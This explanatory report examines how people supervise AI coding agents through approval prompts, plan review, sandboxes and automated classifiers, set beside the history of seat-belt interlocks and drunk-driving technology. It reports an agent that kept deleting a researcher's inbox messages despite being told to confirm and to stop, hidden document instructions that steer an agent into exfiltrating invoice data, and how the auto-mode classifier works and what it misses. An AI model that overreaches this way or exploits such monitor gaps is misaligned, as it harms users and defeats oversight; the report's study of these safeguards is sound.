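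The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little reason to fear a deleted folder and may not have known the project well enough to notice a command that didn't belong. Developers have more to lose and know their own files, but they are often in a hurry to finish something else. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. And a command swapped in from outside is probably easier to notice than a real mistake, which often looks like a sensible next step.

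The gap would remain even if developers working on their own projects refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, because they would still approve 59 percent of them.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, and a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score. Auto mode probably did not succeed by refusing indiscriminately, since it wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of actions in an earlier test on the work of Anthropic's employees. The testers probably did not answer blindly either, because they refused dangerous commands about four and a half times as often as ordinary users refuse prompts of all kinds, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

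Evidence from real work bears on the question of stakes but has its own weaknesses. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode. If they followed Anthropic's advice to approve high-stakes changes themselves, the manual group would have included the riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

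### Do experienced users supervise differently?

People can turn off approval prompts and still supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 percent.

Interruptions also became more frequent. The study counted them by turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, and the most experienced users about 9 percent. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, counting approvals misses much of the supervision.

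But interruptions could become more common even if people supervised less. Users who see every prompt can stop the agent by refusing a command, but once they turn prompts off, they have to interrupt it. Suppose a new user interrupts 5 percent of turns and refuses a command in another 10 percent. If the user later turns prompts off and interrupts 9 percent of turns, the interruption rate has nearly doubled, but the share of turns in which the user corrects the agent has fallen from 15 percent to 9.

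The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. Anthropic's model Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but preventing harm was not a separate category among the five most common reasons.

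Experience may not have caused either trend. People who reach 750 sessions are unusually committed to the product and may have trusted it more from the start. Anthropic notes that they may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have needed a while to set it up the way they wanted.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users do not interrupt more than 90 percent of turns. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many turns needed an interruption. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and most turns probably go well.

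An interruption also comes later than a refusal. It works if the user can undo what the agent has already done, as programmers often can with code changes, but it may come too late if the agent has deleted a database or sent a message. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and did not stop when told to.

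### What independent studies of developers add

A Microsoft study provides some support from outside Anthropic for the idea that supervision moves elsewhere. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) identified four kinds of oversight among developers, who set limits in advance, plan with the agent, monitor it while it works and review the results afterwards. Approving single actions is a small part of this oversight.

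After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. Only 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77 percent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 69 percent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent when necessary.

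Of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues studied, 64 percent often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Developers checked the reading of passwords and other sensitive files most closely, but 21 percent still often approved it without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

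Developers who give their agents more freedom do not seem to make up for it by using more safeguards or looking harder at the prompts they still get. Wu and colleagues compared the freedom that developers gave the agent in 11 kinds of work with how they treated the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, developers who gave the agent more freedom also approved more without close review. None of their 110 comparisons linked more freedom with greater use of safeguards. Wu and colleagues did not test whether these developers interrupted the agent more often, so they have not ruled out Anthropic's explanation.

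Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more. Developers who inspected the agent's changes line by line, however, were less likely to approve four of the most sensitive types of action without close review.

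Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behavior. Wu and colleagues also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because the respondent finished suspiciously fast.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants six Python programming tasks each and an agent to help. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants could inspect the code, test it or question the agent for as long as they liked, so the study tested how well they reviewed finished work rather than how well they approved actions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

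Familiarity with agents made no measurable difference, which counts against the idea that users get better at spotting problems with experience. Programming skill did matter, with advanced programmers fixing 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, although the groups had only seven and six people.

Participants' success rate rose from 28 percent in the first half of the session to 51 percent in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. A visible failure seems to have sharpened their attention only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they fit Mackworth's radar experiments, where feedback helped and attention faded without it. Someone supervising an agent that is usually right gets little of that feedback.

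### Outside coding

Most of this evidence comes from programmers, who can run code to see if it works and often restore an earlier version if it doesn't. In experiments with other kinds of work, people also approved many unsafe requests.

Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. On average, the 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action allowed 40 percent of these seven. The figure falls to 32 percent without a phone call to confirm a flight, which 88 percent of them allowed and many people would consider helpful.

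For another 44 participants, an automated reviewer handled eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven excessive ones. The participants allowed 46 percent of the excessive actions, so seeing fewer prompts did not visibly improve their judgment. The study took about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

The remaining 35 wrote their own rules in advance, choosing whether the assistant could spend money, send or publish information, delete things or read private data always, never or only with permission. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules. When the assistant then asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67 percent of the time. It is unclear why they were more lenient than the other groups. Yan assigned all the later recruits to this group, so it may have differed from the start. Still, their rules suggest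 that people don't resent prompts as such, at least before they have had to answer many.

Users sometimes wrongly approve an action because they lack information rather than because they are careless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a document mislead the agent into copying the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file has an ordinary name, so a user who reads the prompt carefully would see nothing wrong.

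In a test on office tasks of this kind, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Twenty people used each of four prompt designs. With a conventional prompt that gave a short description, participants approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. With the most informative design, which showed the user's original restriction and explained where the file's contents came from, they approved 24 percent. Their median decision time was about twice as long, 33 seconds instead of 16, and they approved slightly fewer of the safe requests, 86 percent compared with 92.

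Yan's participants refused about 60 percent of the excessive actions when every action needed their approval, and Hossain's refused 45 percent of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt. Both rates were far higher than the 13.6 percent among Anthropic's testers. The studies differed in their tasks and in what counted as unsafe, but another likely reason is that more than a third of Yan's requests and half of Hossain's were bad, which gave people cause for suspicion. Anthropic's testers saw only one planted danger, in some cases after more than 50 ordinary prompts, and everyday use is probably more like that.

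Supervision did help in an experiment with agents that browse the web. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined page designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent, often because they stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But they also focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

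These experiments can't show how often people outside programming turn prompts off in daily use. In early 2026, software development accounted for nearly half of the agent actions Anthropic saw through the programming interface it offers other companies, and no other field exceeded a few percent. Across all these actions, people appeared to be involved in 87 percent of those on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent of those on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a human where there was none. Anthropic warns that the move from approving actions to monitoring them may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. In October 2026 it nevertheless announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, citing approval rates and an experiment that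 came only from Claude Code.

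## How political backlash removes a control

The seat-belt interlock requirement lasted a little over 14 months. Nearly half of drivers got around the device, but this removed it only for them. Many others wanted to disable theirs but had not. These drivers had the most to gain from a change in the law, because those who had already disconnected the device had little left to complain about.

### The repeal of 1974

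According to the National Academies, some motorists learned to disable the interlock and others complained to their elected representatives. The summary of the 2004 review by its Transportation Research Board calls the opposition "hardly surprising". Only 12 to 15 percent of people wore belts, no law required them to, many found the belts clumsy and uncomfortable, and the sensors that detected occupants were unreliable. The board adds that drivers could not idle the engine or move the car slowly without buckling up. It also faults NHTSA for introducing the device quickly, without adequate field trials, to a largely unprepared public.

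The case for keeping the interlock was that belts saved lives and many more drivers wore them in cars that had it. Critics objected that it misfired and that it took a decision away from the car's owner. A better sensor could have reduced the misfires, but the government would still have been making the decision for the owner.

The Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments, enacted on October 27, 1974, barred NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a buzzer that sounds for more than eight seconds. According to a letter from NHTSA to Senator Thomas Eagleton, the agency deleted the interlock requirement on October 29 and changed the buzzer requirement on December 3. The new requirement was for a light that came on for four to eight seconds after the driver turned the ignition, with a sound of the same length if the driver's lap belt was not in use. Carmakers could choose between the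 old and new systems until February 24, 1975, when the new one became mandatory.

Eagleton wrote to NHTSA three weeks after the law passed, about cars that people already owned. Chrysler had suggested that the agency's regulations made it harder to disconnect the devices than Congress had intended. NHTSA replied that it had no regulations on disconnection, because its standard covered only what the factory installed.

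In 1974 Congress banned long buzzers, a milder control, along with the interlocks that people resented. The ban on buzzers may have done more harm than the ban on interlocks, because the continuous reminder did better than the interlock when Westefeld and Phillips later compared owners. Congress did not have those results when it acted.

### What the short chime achieved

Westefeld and Phillips tested the replacement in Phoenix, Arizona. They fitted 818 rental cars with one of six reminder systems, including the new light and chime, and observers made 5,429 checks of drivers leaving the airport. The share of drivers wearing lap and shoulder belts was 13.1 percent in cars with the eight-second light and chime and 12.8 percent in cars with no reminder.

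Renters rarely tamper with a car, so evasion probably doesn't explain why the chime failed. But the study could have missed a small benefit. If the observations were spread evenly over the six systems and the comparison group, the margin of error on that difference would be about plus or minus three percentage points. The survey of private owners found a larger gap of nine percentage points, but it relied on self-reports.

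The most effective system in Phoenix added a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up and logic that checked whether the driver had sat down before buckling. The law's limit on buzzers did not rule out a silent light. NHTSA nevertheless kept the short warning, and the Transportation Research Board found no empirical justification for its length.

### How the ban loosened

The 1974 law restricted what NHTSA could require, but carmakers could still install stronger systems. They remembered the interlock and hesitated for decades, for what the National Academies describes as perceived legal and marketing reasons. Ford eventually introduced a belt reminder that chimes and flashes on and off for up to five minutes. In a study at two locations in Oklahoma, belt use was 7 percent higher among drivers of Fords with this reminder than among drivers of other late-model Fords.

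Belt use rose mostly by other means. In 1984 the Secretary of Transportation, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic belts, but offered to consider dropping the order if states with two-thirds of the US population passed suitable belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers wanted the order dropped, so they lobbied heavily for the laws. The states missed the target, but by 1992 belt laws covered 93 percent of the population. Observed belt use rose from about 14 percent in 1984 to about 75 percent in the early 2000s, a gain that the National Academies attributes largely to the laws and well-publicized enforcement.

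This was hard to predict from opinion polls. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over policies that forced people to wear belts, whether by interlock or by fines. Most states then introduced the fines anyway. A belt law applies to everyone, but the car still starts, so a driver with a good reason to move it unbelted can do so at a small risk of a ticket.

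By 2004 a belt control would also have inconvenienced far fewer people. About a fifth of drivers said they wore belts only some or most of the time, and about 4 percent said they rarely or never did. NHTSA interviewed drivers about a device that kept the car out of gear until they buckled up. More than 85 percent thought it would work, but fewer than half found it acceptable, and 71 percent of those who rarely or never wore belts found it unacceptable. Nearly two-thirds of part-time belt users found the stronger reminders acceptable. The National Academies recommended that Congress lift the eight-second limit, but saw no compelling need to let NHTSA require interlocks again. They suggested considering interlocks only for high-risk groups such as drunk or teenage drivers.

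Congress did something similar in 2012, lifting the limit on buzzers but keeping the ban on requiring an interlock. In January 2025 the agency issued a rule that requires stronger front-seat warnings and adds warnings for the rear seats. The agency had gone almost 40 years without the power to require a longer buzzer. The ban on requiring interlocks is still in place, although the unreliable sensors and awkward belts that helped bring it about are gone.

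### Section 24220 and the votes against it

In November 2021 Congress again ordered a device that could stop people from driving. Section 24220 of that year's infrastructure law directs NHTSA to write a standard for technology that detects impaired drivers in new passenger cars. Supporters and opponents often call the provision the HALT Drunk Driving Act.

NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, quotes the legal definition of this technology. The device may monitor driving for signs of possible impairment, measure whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or do both. If it detects either, it must "prevent or limit" the car's operation. It must also work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without direct action by the people in the car. *Anti-Drunk Driving Technology Will Save Lives* (2026), a fact sheet from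 Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), stresses that such a device is not a breathalyzer and that sober drivers would not notice it.

The law set a deadline of November 15, 2024, and allowed up to three more years if a standard could not meet the ordinary legal tests for car safety rules. In January 2024 NHTSA asked the public for information and received more than 3,000 distinct comments. It has not issued a regulation since.

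Streetsblog USA (2024) reported that Republican legislators had been trying to rescind the requirement ever since Congress passed it. They have mostly tried to deny NHTSA the money to carry it out.

| Date | Who voted | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 | House of Representatives | Block funding | 201 | 229 |
| January 2026 | House of Representatives | Block funding | 164 | 268 |
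| June 2026 | House Appropriations Committee | Block funding for the rule, permit a study | 33 | 26 |

Support for blocking the funding fell from 47 percent of votes in 2023 to 38 percent in January 2026. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky sponsored the January amendment (Molina, 2026, *Killswitch Engage*). Republicans held a House majority at the time, so dozens of them must have voted against it. The Dallas Express noted afterwards that the requirement remained in effect.

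In April, another opponent, Representative Chip Roy of Texas, drafted a one-sentence repeal of the whole section (Roy's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (2026)). The milder June amendment denied funds for the rule but provided that the Secretary of Transportation "may study" the technology. One of its three sponsors, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez of Washington, was a Democrat. The amendment passed 33 to 26 (Moran's *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision* (2026)), and the committee then approved the full transportation and housing bill containing it by 34 to 27 (Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026)).

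The committee's vote does not show that the House had changed its mind, because the committee is not a representative sample of the House and was voting on a different proposal. NHTSA had also told Congress in February that no suitable technology was ready, which may have made a study seem more sensible than a rule.

As of early December 2026, Section 24220 is still law and the House committee's funding block has not taken effect. Congress did not finish its annual spending bills by the autumn, so it passed a stopgap that funds the government at the previous year's levels until December 11 (APTA, 2026, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had its own draft of the transportation bill by November 16, but Senator Mike Rounds, a member of that committee, expected another stopgap until February or March (Trapnell,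 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). If Congress passes one without the block, the House bill will expire with the current Congress in January, and opponents of Section 24220 will have to start again.

Even if the block passed, it would be weaker than the ban of 1974. A spending bill for fiscal year 2027 covers spending only until September 30, 2027, about six weeks before the latest date the law allows for the standard. Opponents would then need to renew the block, whereas the interlock ban stayed in place without further votes. But a funding block can stop work on a rule without anyone having to argue that the law itself is wrong.

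### Lives, privacy and stranded drivers

Supporters point to the number of drunk-driving deaths. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving at least one driver over the legal alcohol limit, about 30 percent of all traffic deaths. NHTSA's figure for 2024 was 11,904, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026). In response to the June vote, MADD (2026) cited an IIHS estimate that the law would save more than 10,000 lives a year when fully implemented.

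That estimate is a distant best case. Saving 10,000 lives a year would mean preventing 84 percent of the deaths recorded in 2024, so almost every car would need the device and it would have to catch almost every drunk driver. Cars stay on the road for well over a decade, so the benefit would build up slowly as people replaced them. But even a tenth of the estimated benefit would mean 1,000 lives saved a year.

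Privacy is the opponents' main argument. Representative Michael Cloud of Texas, who led the June amendment, objected to a system that "treats every law abiding American driver as a suspect" and warned of cars becoming data collection points. Andy Harris, chairman of the conservative House Freedom Caucus, described the prospect as the federal government controlling people's cars. Moran reports both statements.

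MADD replies that the law does not authorize remote shutdown, location tracking, the sharing of driver data or access by the police. The phrase "kill switch" does suggest that someone else can shut off the car, and journalists have tried to correct that impression. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, addressed rumors that the government would switch cars off remotely, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* responded to similar posts on social media. Still, opponents are right that the law requires cars that can prevent or limit driving based on an automated assessment of the driver.

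Even if the law doesn't authorize data collection, as MADD replies, it doesn't necessarily forbid carmakers to collect data. In February, NHTSA listed privacy and cybersecurity among the problems it must still resolve. Streetsblog USA points out that monitoring systems generally do not store the images they analyze, and a rule prohibiting storage would make that practice mandatory. MADD says it would work with any member of Congress on privacy, but the June amendment only removed the funding and added no privacy protection.

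Opponents also worry that the device will stop sober people from driving. Some critics suggest it might disable a car because the driver blinked or swerved on ice. Fix (2026), in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, argues that error-prone technology could leave sober drivers stranded. No one can check these predictions against experience, because no such device is on sale. NHTSA has worked with a carmakers' research body since 2008 on sensors that measure alcohol through breath or touch, and several states have fitted an early version to government vehicles. But that version requires the driver to blow toward the sensor, so it is not yet passive, and the agency found no production car that could passively measure whether a driver was over the limit. Most of the camera systems it reviewed are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness rather than alcohol.

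### Why 99.9 percent accuracy could mean millions of errors

NHTSA has not decided how accurate the technology must be, but it warns in its report that even 99.9 percent accuracy "could result in millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. These would include stopping sober drivers and missing drunk ones. NHTSA does not show how it arrived at that range, and a simple calculation gives a larger number.

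Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year. If every car had the device, and it checked the driver once per trip and was wrong one time in 1,000 for drunk and sober drivers alike, it would make 227 million errors a year. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one trip in 1,800.

| | Impaired trips | Sober trips |
|---|---:|---:|
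| All trips | 127 million | 226,873 million |
| Device stops or limits the car | 126.9 million | 226.9 million |
| Device lets the driver continue | 0.1 million | 226,646 million |

In this example the device catches nearly every drunk driver, yet 64 percent of the people it stops are sober. Sober trips are so much more common than drunk ones that even a tiny error rate produces more wrongful stops than correct ones. Someone who makes three trips a day would be wrongly stopped about once a year.

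The share of stopped people who are sober depends partly on how common drunk driving is. If there were ten times as many impaired trips, only 15 percent of the people stopped would be sober. But the number of sober people stopped would stay at about 226 million. To bring it down to one million, the device would have to be right on 99.9996 percent of sober trips. NHTSA knows of no technology whose maker claims to come close to even 99.9 percent.

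NHTSA's lower range may apply to a period when only some cars have the device. If equipped cars made 5 percent of all trips, the same error rate would produce about 11 million errors a year.

If two tests were independent, requiring both to find the driver drunk before the device intervened would cut wrongful stops from 227 million to about 227,000 a year and double the number of drunk drivers it missed, to about 254,000. But two tests by the same sensor are rarely independent, because whatever misled the first, such as alcohol on a passenger's breath, is probably still present for the second. Errors would also cluster by driver, so some might have a false alarm every week and others never.

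The consequence of an error matters as much as its frequency. A car that will not leave a parking space is a nuisance, or worse in an emergency. NHTSA warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended effects. The agency is studying warning lights, which would make a false alarm far less harmful, but Section 24220 requires a system that prevents or limits driving, and a light alone would do neither.

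The device could do more good than harm even if it made 227 million wrongful stops. NHTSA puts the full cost of a traffic death at about $14.1 million, so saving 10,000 lives a year would be worth $141 billion. That would outweigh the wrongful stops unless they did more than about $620 of harm each, on average. This estimate leaves out the cost of the devices, any deaths that wrongful stops caused, and the injuries the devices would prevent. Politically, the comparison is less favorable, because sober drivers would know when the device had stopped them, but people would seldom know that it had saved them.

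### Alcohol interlocks for convicted drivers

The alcohol interlock, another device that keeps drunk people from driving, has avoided this fate. It requires the driver to blow into a breath tester before the car will start, and US states use it for people convicted of drunk driving. NHTSA describes interlocks as proven to prevent alcohol-impaired driving among these drivers. It says it provides strong support for state interlock laws in the same report where it explains why the passive device is not ready.

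According to MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026), the interlocks have stopped more than 5.7 million attempts to drive drunk. This figure counts failed breath tests and can't be treated as a number of prevented crashes, because one person may try several times in an evening and some would have arrived home safely. It averages about 285,000 attempts a year over 20 years, a small fraction of the estimated 127 million impaired trips in 2020.

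Alcohol interlocks have outlasted seat-belt interlocks even though they demand much more of each user. The driver has to give a breath sample, and a driver who fails can't fix the problem by buckling up. But alcohol interlocks burden few people, and a conviction gives the state a specific reason to distrust each of them. A legislator who votes to require them is unlikely to hear from thousands of constituents whose cars wouldn't start, as could happen with a seat-belt interlock when there was a bag of groceries on the seat.

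The same narrowness makes the requirement hard to extend. In 2026, MADD gave half of the states failing grades for their laws in this area. In August, a California Senate committee removed an interlock requirement for first-time offenders from a bill (KFI AM 640, *Lawmakers Gut Major DUI Reform Bill*, 2026), although the bill had widespread support in the state capital (Hepler and Lewis, *Lawmakers gut major DUI reform through 'hostile amendments'*, 2026). Interlocks for convicted drivers have survived, but broad approval has not been enough to extend them to everyone convicted.

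### Which conditions predict repeal

Five conditions could plausibly lead a legislature to remove a control: it burdens everyone, it often malfunctions, it is introduced at short notice, it blocks legitimate use, and people doubt its benefit. The 1974 interlock met all five, so that case alone cannot establish which of them mattered. Comparing it with other controls helps to separate their effects, but there are too few cases for more than a tentative answer.

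A control seems more likely to provoke backlash when it both burdens everyone and can block them from using the product. Either feature alone can survive. State belt laws apply to nearly all drivers and have lasted for decades, and alcohol interlocks remain in use even though they block people every day. The seat-belt interlock combined the two, since it could stop any owner of a new car from driving, including for reasons unrelated to safety. Section 24220 raises the same prospect. MADD describes a passive device as affecting only impaired drivers, which would be true if it never made a mistake. False detections would extend the burden to everyone else, so the device needs to be accurate for political as well as technical reasons.

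Malfunctions helped turn people against the 1974 seat-belt interlock. But Tesla's steering-wheel sensor has given drivers far more frequent false alarms without any comparable movement in Congress. Those drivers can switch the automation off and steer, and no US law requires the reminders, so an annoyed owner complains to Tesla. Carmakers can also loosen their own controls before the annoyance spreads. When the government mandates a control, carmakers can't loosen it on their own, and annoyed drivers have a law to campaign against.

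Short notice probably worsened the backlash in 1974, when carmakers had to replace a buzzer introduced less than two years earlier with a device that few people had tried. Five years of preparation for Section 24220 have spared drivers an unreliable device, but have also given opponents repeated chances to cut off its funding while supporters cannot point to any lives saved. A longer timetable seems to help only if it produces convincing trials.

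People who doubt a control's benefit may see little point in the behavior it enforces, or they may object to the control itself. In the early 1970s, many people saw little point in wearing a seat belt. In the current dispute, the opponents Moran quotes object to monitoring and to a government role in controlling the car, but they do not defend drunk driving. Public campaigns about the dangers of alcohol would therefore do little to win them over, but a published error rate or a legal limit on data might persuade some.

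Irritation in use also cannot have caused the opposition in 2023, because the 201 members who voted to block funding did so before NHTSA had formally asked the public how the technology should work and before any driver had used a device that met the law's definition. Reactance theory fits better because it predicts resistance when people merely expect to lose a freedom, but distrust of government and ordinary party politics could produce the same votes. Legislators' votes are also an imperfect guide to what drivers would do. Some people who dislike the idea might never notice a device that worked well, and some supporters might change their minds the first time it stopped them from driving home sober.

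## What can replace constant approval

Companies that make coding agents can remove an unpopular control with a software update, without waiting for a legislature. During 2026 several of them moved away from asking users to approve every step. Instead, the user can approve a plan, the agent can ask only about actions that are hard to undo or that affect outside systems, the company can confine the agent to an isolated workspace, or a second AI system can review actions in the user's place. Products often combine these methods.

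### Approving a plan

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a proposal, but normally can't edit the project until the user accepts it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can rewrite the plan, send the agent back to keep planning, or accept it and then either approve each edit or leave the rest to automated review. One decision on a plan can replace dozens of approvals. Users reject 39 percent of plans, which suggests they take the decision seriously.

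But if a test fails halfway through, the agent may take steps that weren't in the plan. Users also have to ask for a plan. Plan approval is optional in both Claude Code and Cursor, according to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of human responsibility in software work done with agents.

### Asking only about consequential actions

An agent can also work freely until it is about to do something the user could not easily reverse, or something that affects other people's systems. By default, the coding agent Devin asks before it deploys software to a hosted server. Claude Code users can write a rule that makes the agent ask before it sends code to a shared repository, even when automated review handles everything else.

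Someone has to sort the actions into classes in advance, and the classes are not obvious. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening an agent's freedom one class of action at a time. Operators can often reverse a service restart by restarting again, but replacing credentials may lock them out of the systems they need for the repair. The book describes one practitioner's suggestion to give an agent more freedom once people approve about 95 percent of its proposals unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports that figure. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of all prompts, so such a threshold could exempt actions whose prompts nobody reads. The rate at which people later have to roll back approved actions is a better guide, because it depends less on how carefully they answered the prompts.

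The same command can also be harmless in one project and destructive in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files before rebuilding a program. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another, where the build instructions define "clean" differently, it also deletes the source code and its history. A control that requires approval only for dangerous-looking commands would let it run without approval in both projects.

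Undoing mistakes afterwards cannot fully replace approval. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested a system that lets the agent make changes, then shows the agent a summary so that it can reverse any mistakes. Of 682 risky tasks, 21 percent ended in harm, about the same as the 20 percent without approval, partly because nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it.

### Confining the agent

A sandbox limits what an action can affect, even if nobody reviews the action. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes an agent that has no network access by default and can typically change files only in the current project. Because of these limits, only 720 of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's sample would have needed approval.

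Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do, and warns that the possible damage grows as agents gain more access. Isolation limits that damage. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, quotes Anthropic's example that if credentials never enter the sandbox, the agent can't send them out, whatever made it try. Isolation is the most dependable of the four substitutes because it doesn't depend on a tired user or a fallible model.

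Sandboxing also takes a lot of maintenance. According to Anthropic, someone must configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. OpenAI compromises internally by allowing expected network destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones. Isolation can also hide an agent's activity from a company's security monitoring tools, which Forkast reports that compliance teams regard as a serious blind spot.

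A sandbox does not protect the files the user puts inside it. Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deleted or overwrote one of the user's files. Although every experiment ran in an isolated container without network access, 72 percent of these tasks ended in harm when the agent needed no approval. A copy of the project kept outside the sandbox would make most of these losses recoverable.

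### How automated review works

Claude Code's auto mode reviews only some of the agent's actions. The software first checks each proposed action against the user's rules, which may allow it, block it or require the user's approval. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let the agent run any program. Most file reads and most edits within the project folder then go ahead without review, since users can inspect and reverse the edits later. A second model, called the classifier, reviews almost everything else, mainly shell commands, network requests and changes outside the folder.

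The classifier decides in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, the second stage reasons through the case and can overrule it. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. They also don't receive the results of earlier commands, because those might contain misleading text. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job by number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

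By default, the classifier blocks actions such as deleting cloud storage en masse, changing live systems and overwriting a repository's shared history. A user can lift many of these blocks in conversation, but must name both the type of action and the specific target. The user can also add restrictions by giving an instruction such as "don't push", which makes the classifier block attempts to send code to the shared repository until the user withdraws the instruction. But the restriction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for any restriction that must be guaranteed.

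When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. If nobody is there to ask, as can happen with an unattended script, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with other work.

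OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement for Codex, except that the reviewer handles only requests to go beyond what the sandbox and its rules allow. The reviewer also receives the results of earlier commands and can run its own read-only checks. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, stop the agent's current turn.

### Two kinds of error

Automated review can block a harmless action or miss a harmful one. In March 2026 Anthropic published rates for both errors, measuring wrongful blocks on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorized.

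| Version tested | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the wrongful blocks but lets more overreaching actions through. If 50 of every 10,000 actions overreached, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 846 actions and miss about three of the 50, while both stages together would wrongly block about 40 and miss eight or nine. The first stage alone would therefore wrongly block about 155 more actions for each additional overreaching action it caught. At its wrongful-block rate of 8.5 percent, harmless actions alone would use up a session's limit of twenty blocks after about 235 actions, bringing back the prompts the reviewer was meant to replace. At the two-stage rate of 0.4 percent, reaching the limit would take about 5,000 actions.

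The 17 percent figure is imprecise because it represents only about nine misses in a sample of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The sample also includes only cases where an employee refused the action or where someone or something flagged it afterwards, so it omits overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the change's history.

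OpenAI's reviewer missed a similar share, 9.7 percent, of artificial cases of overreach, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

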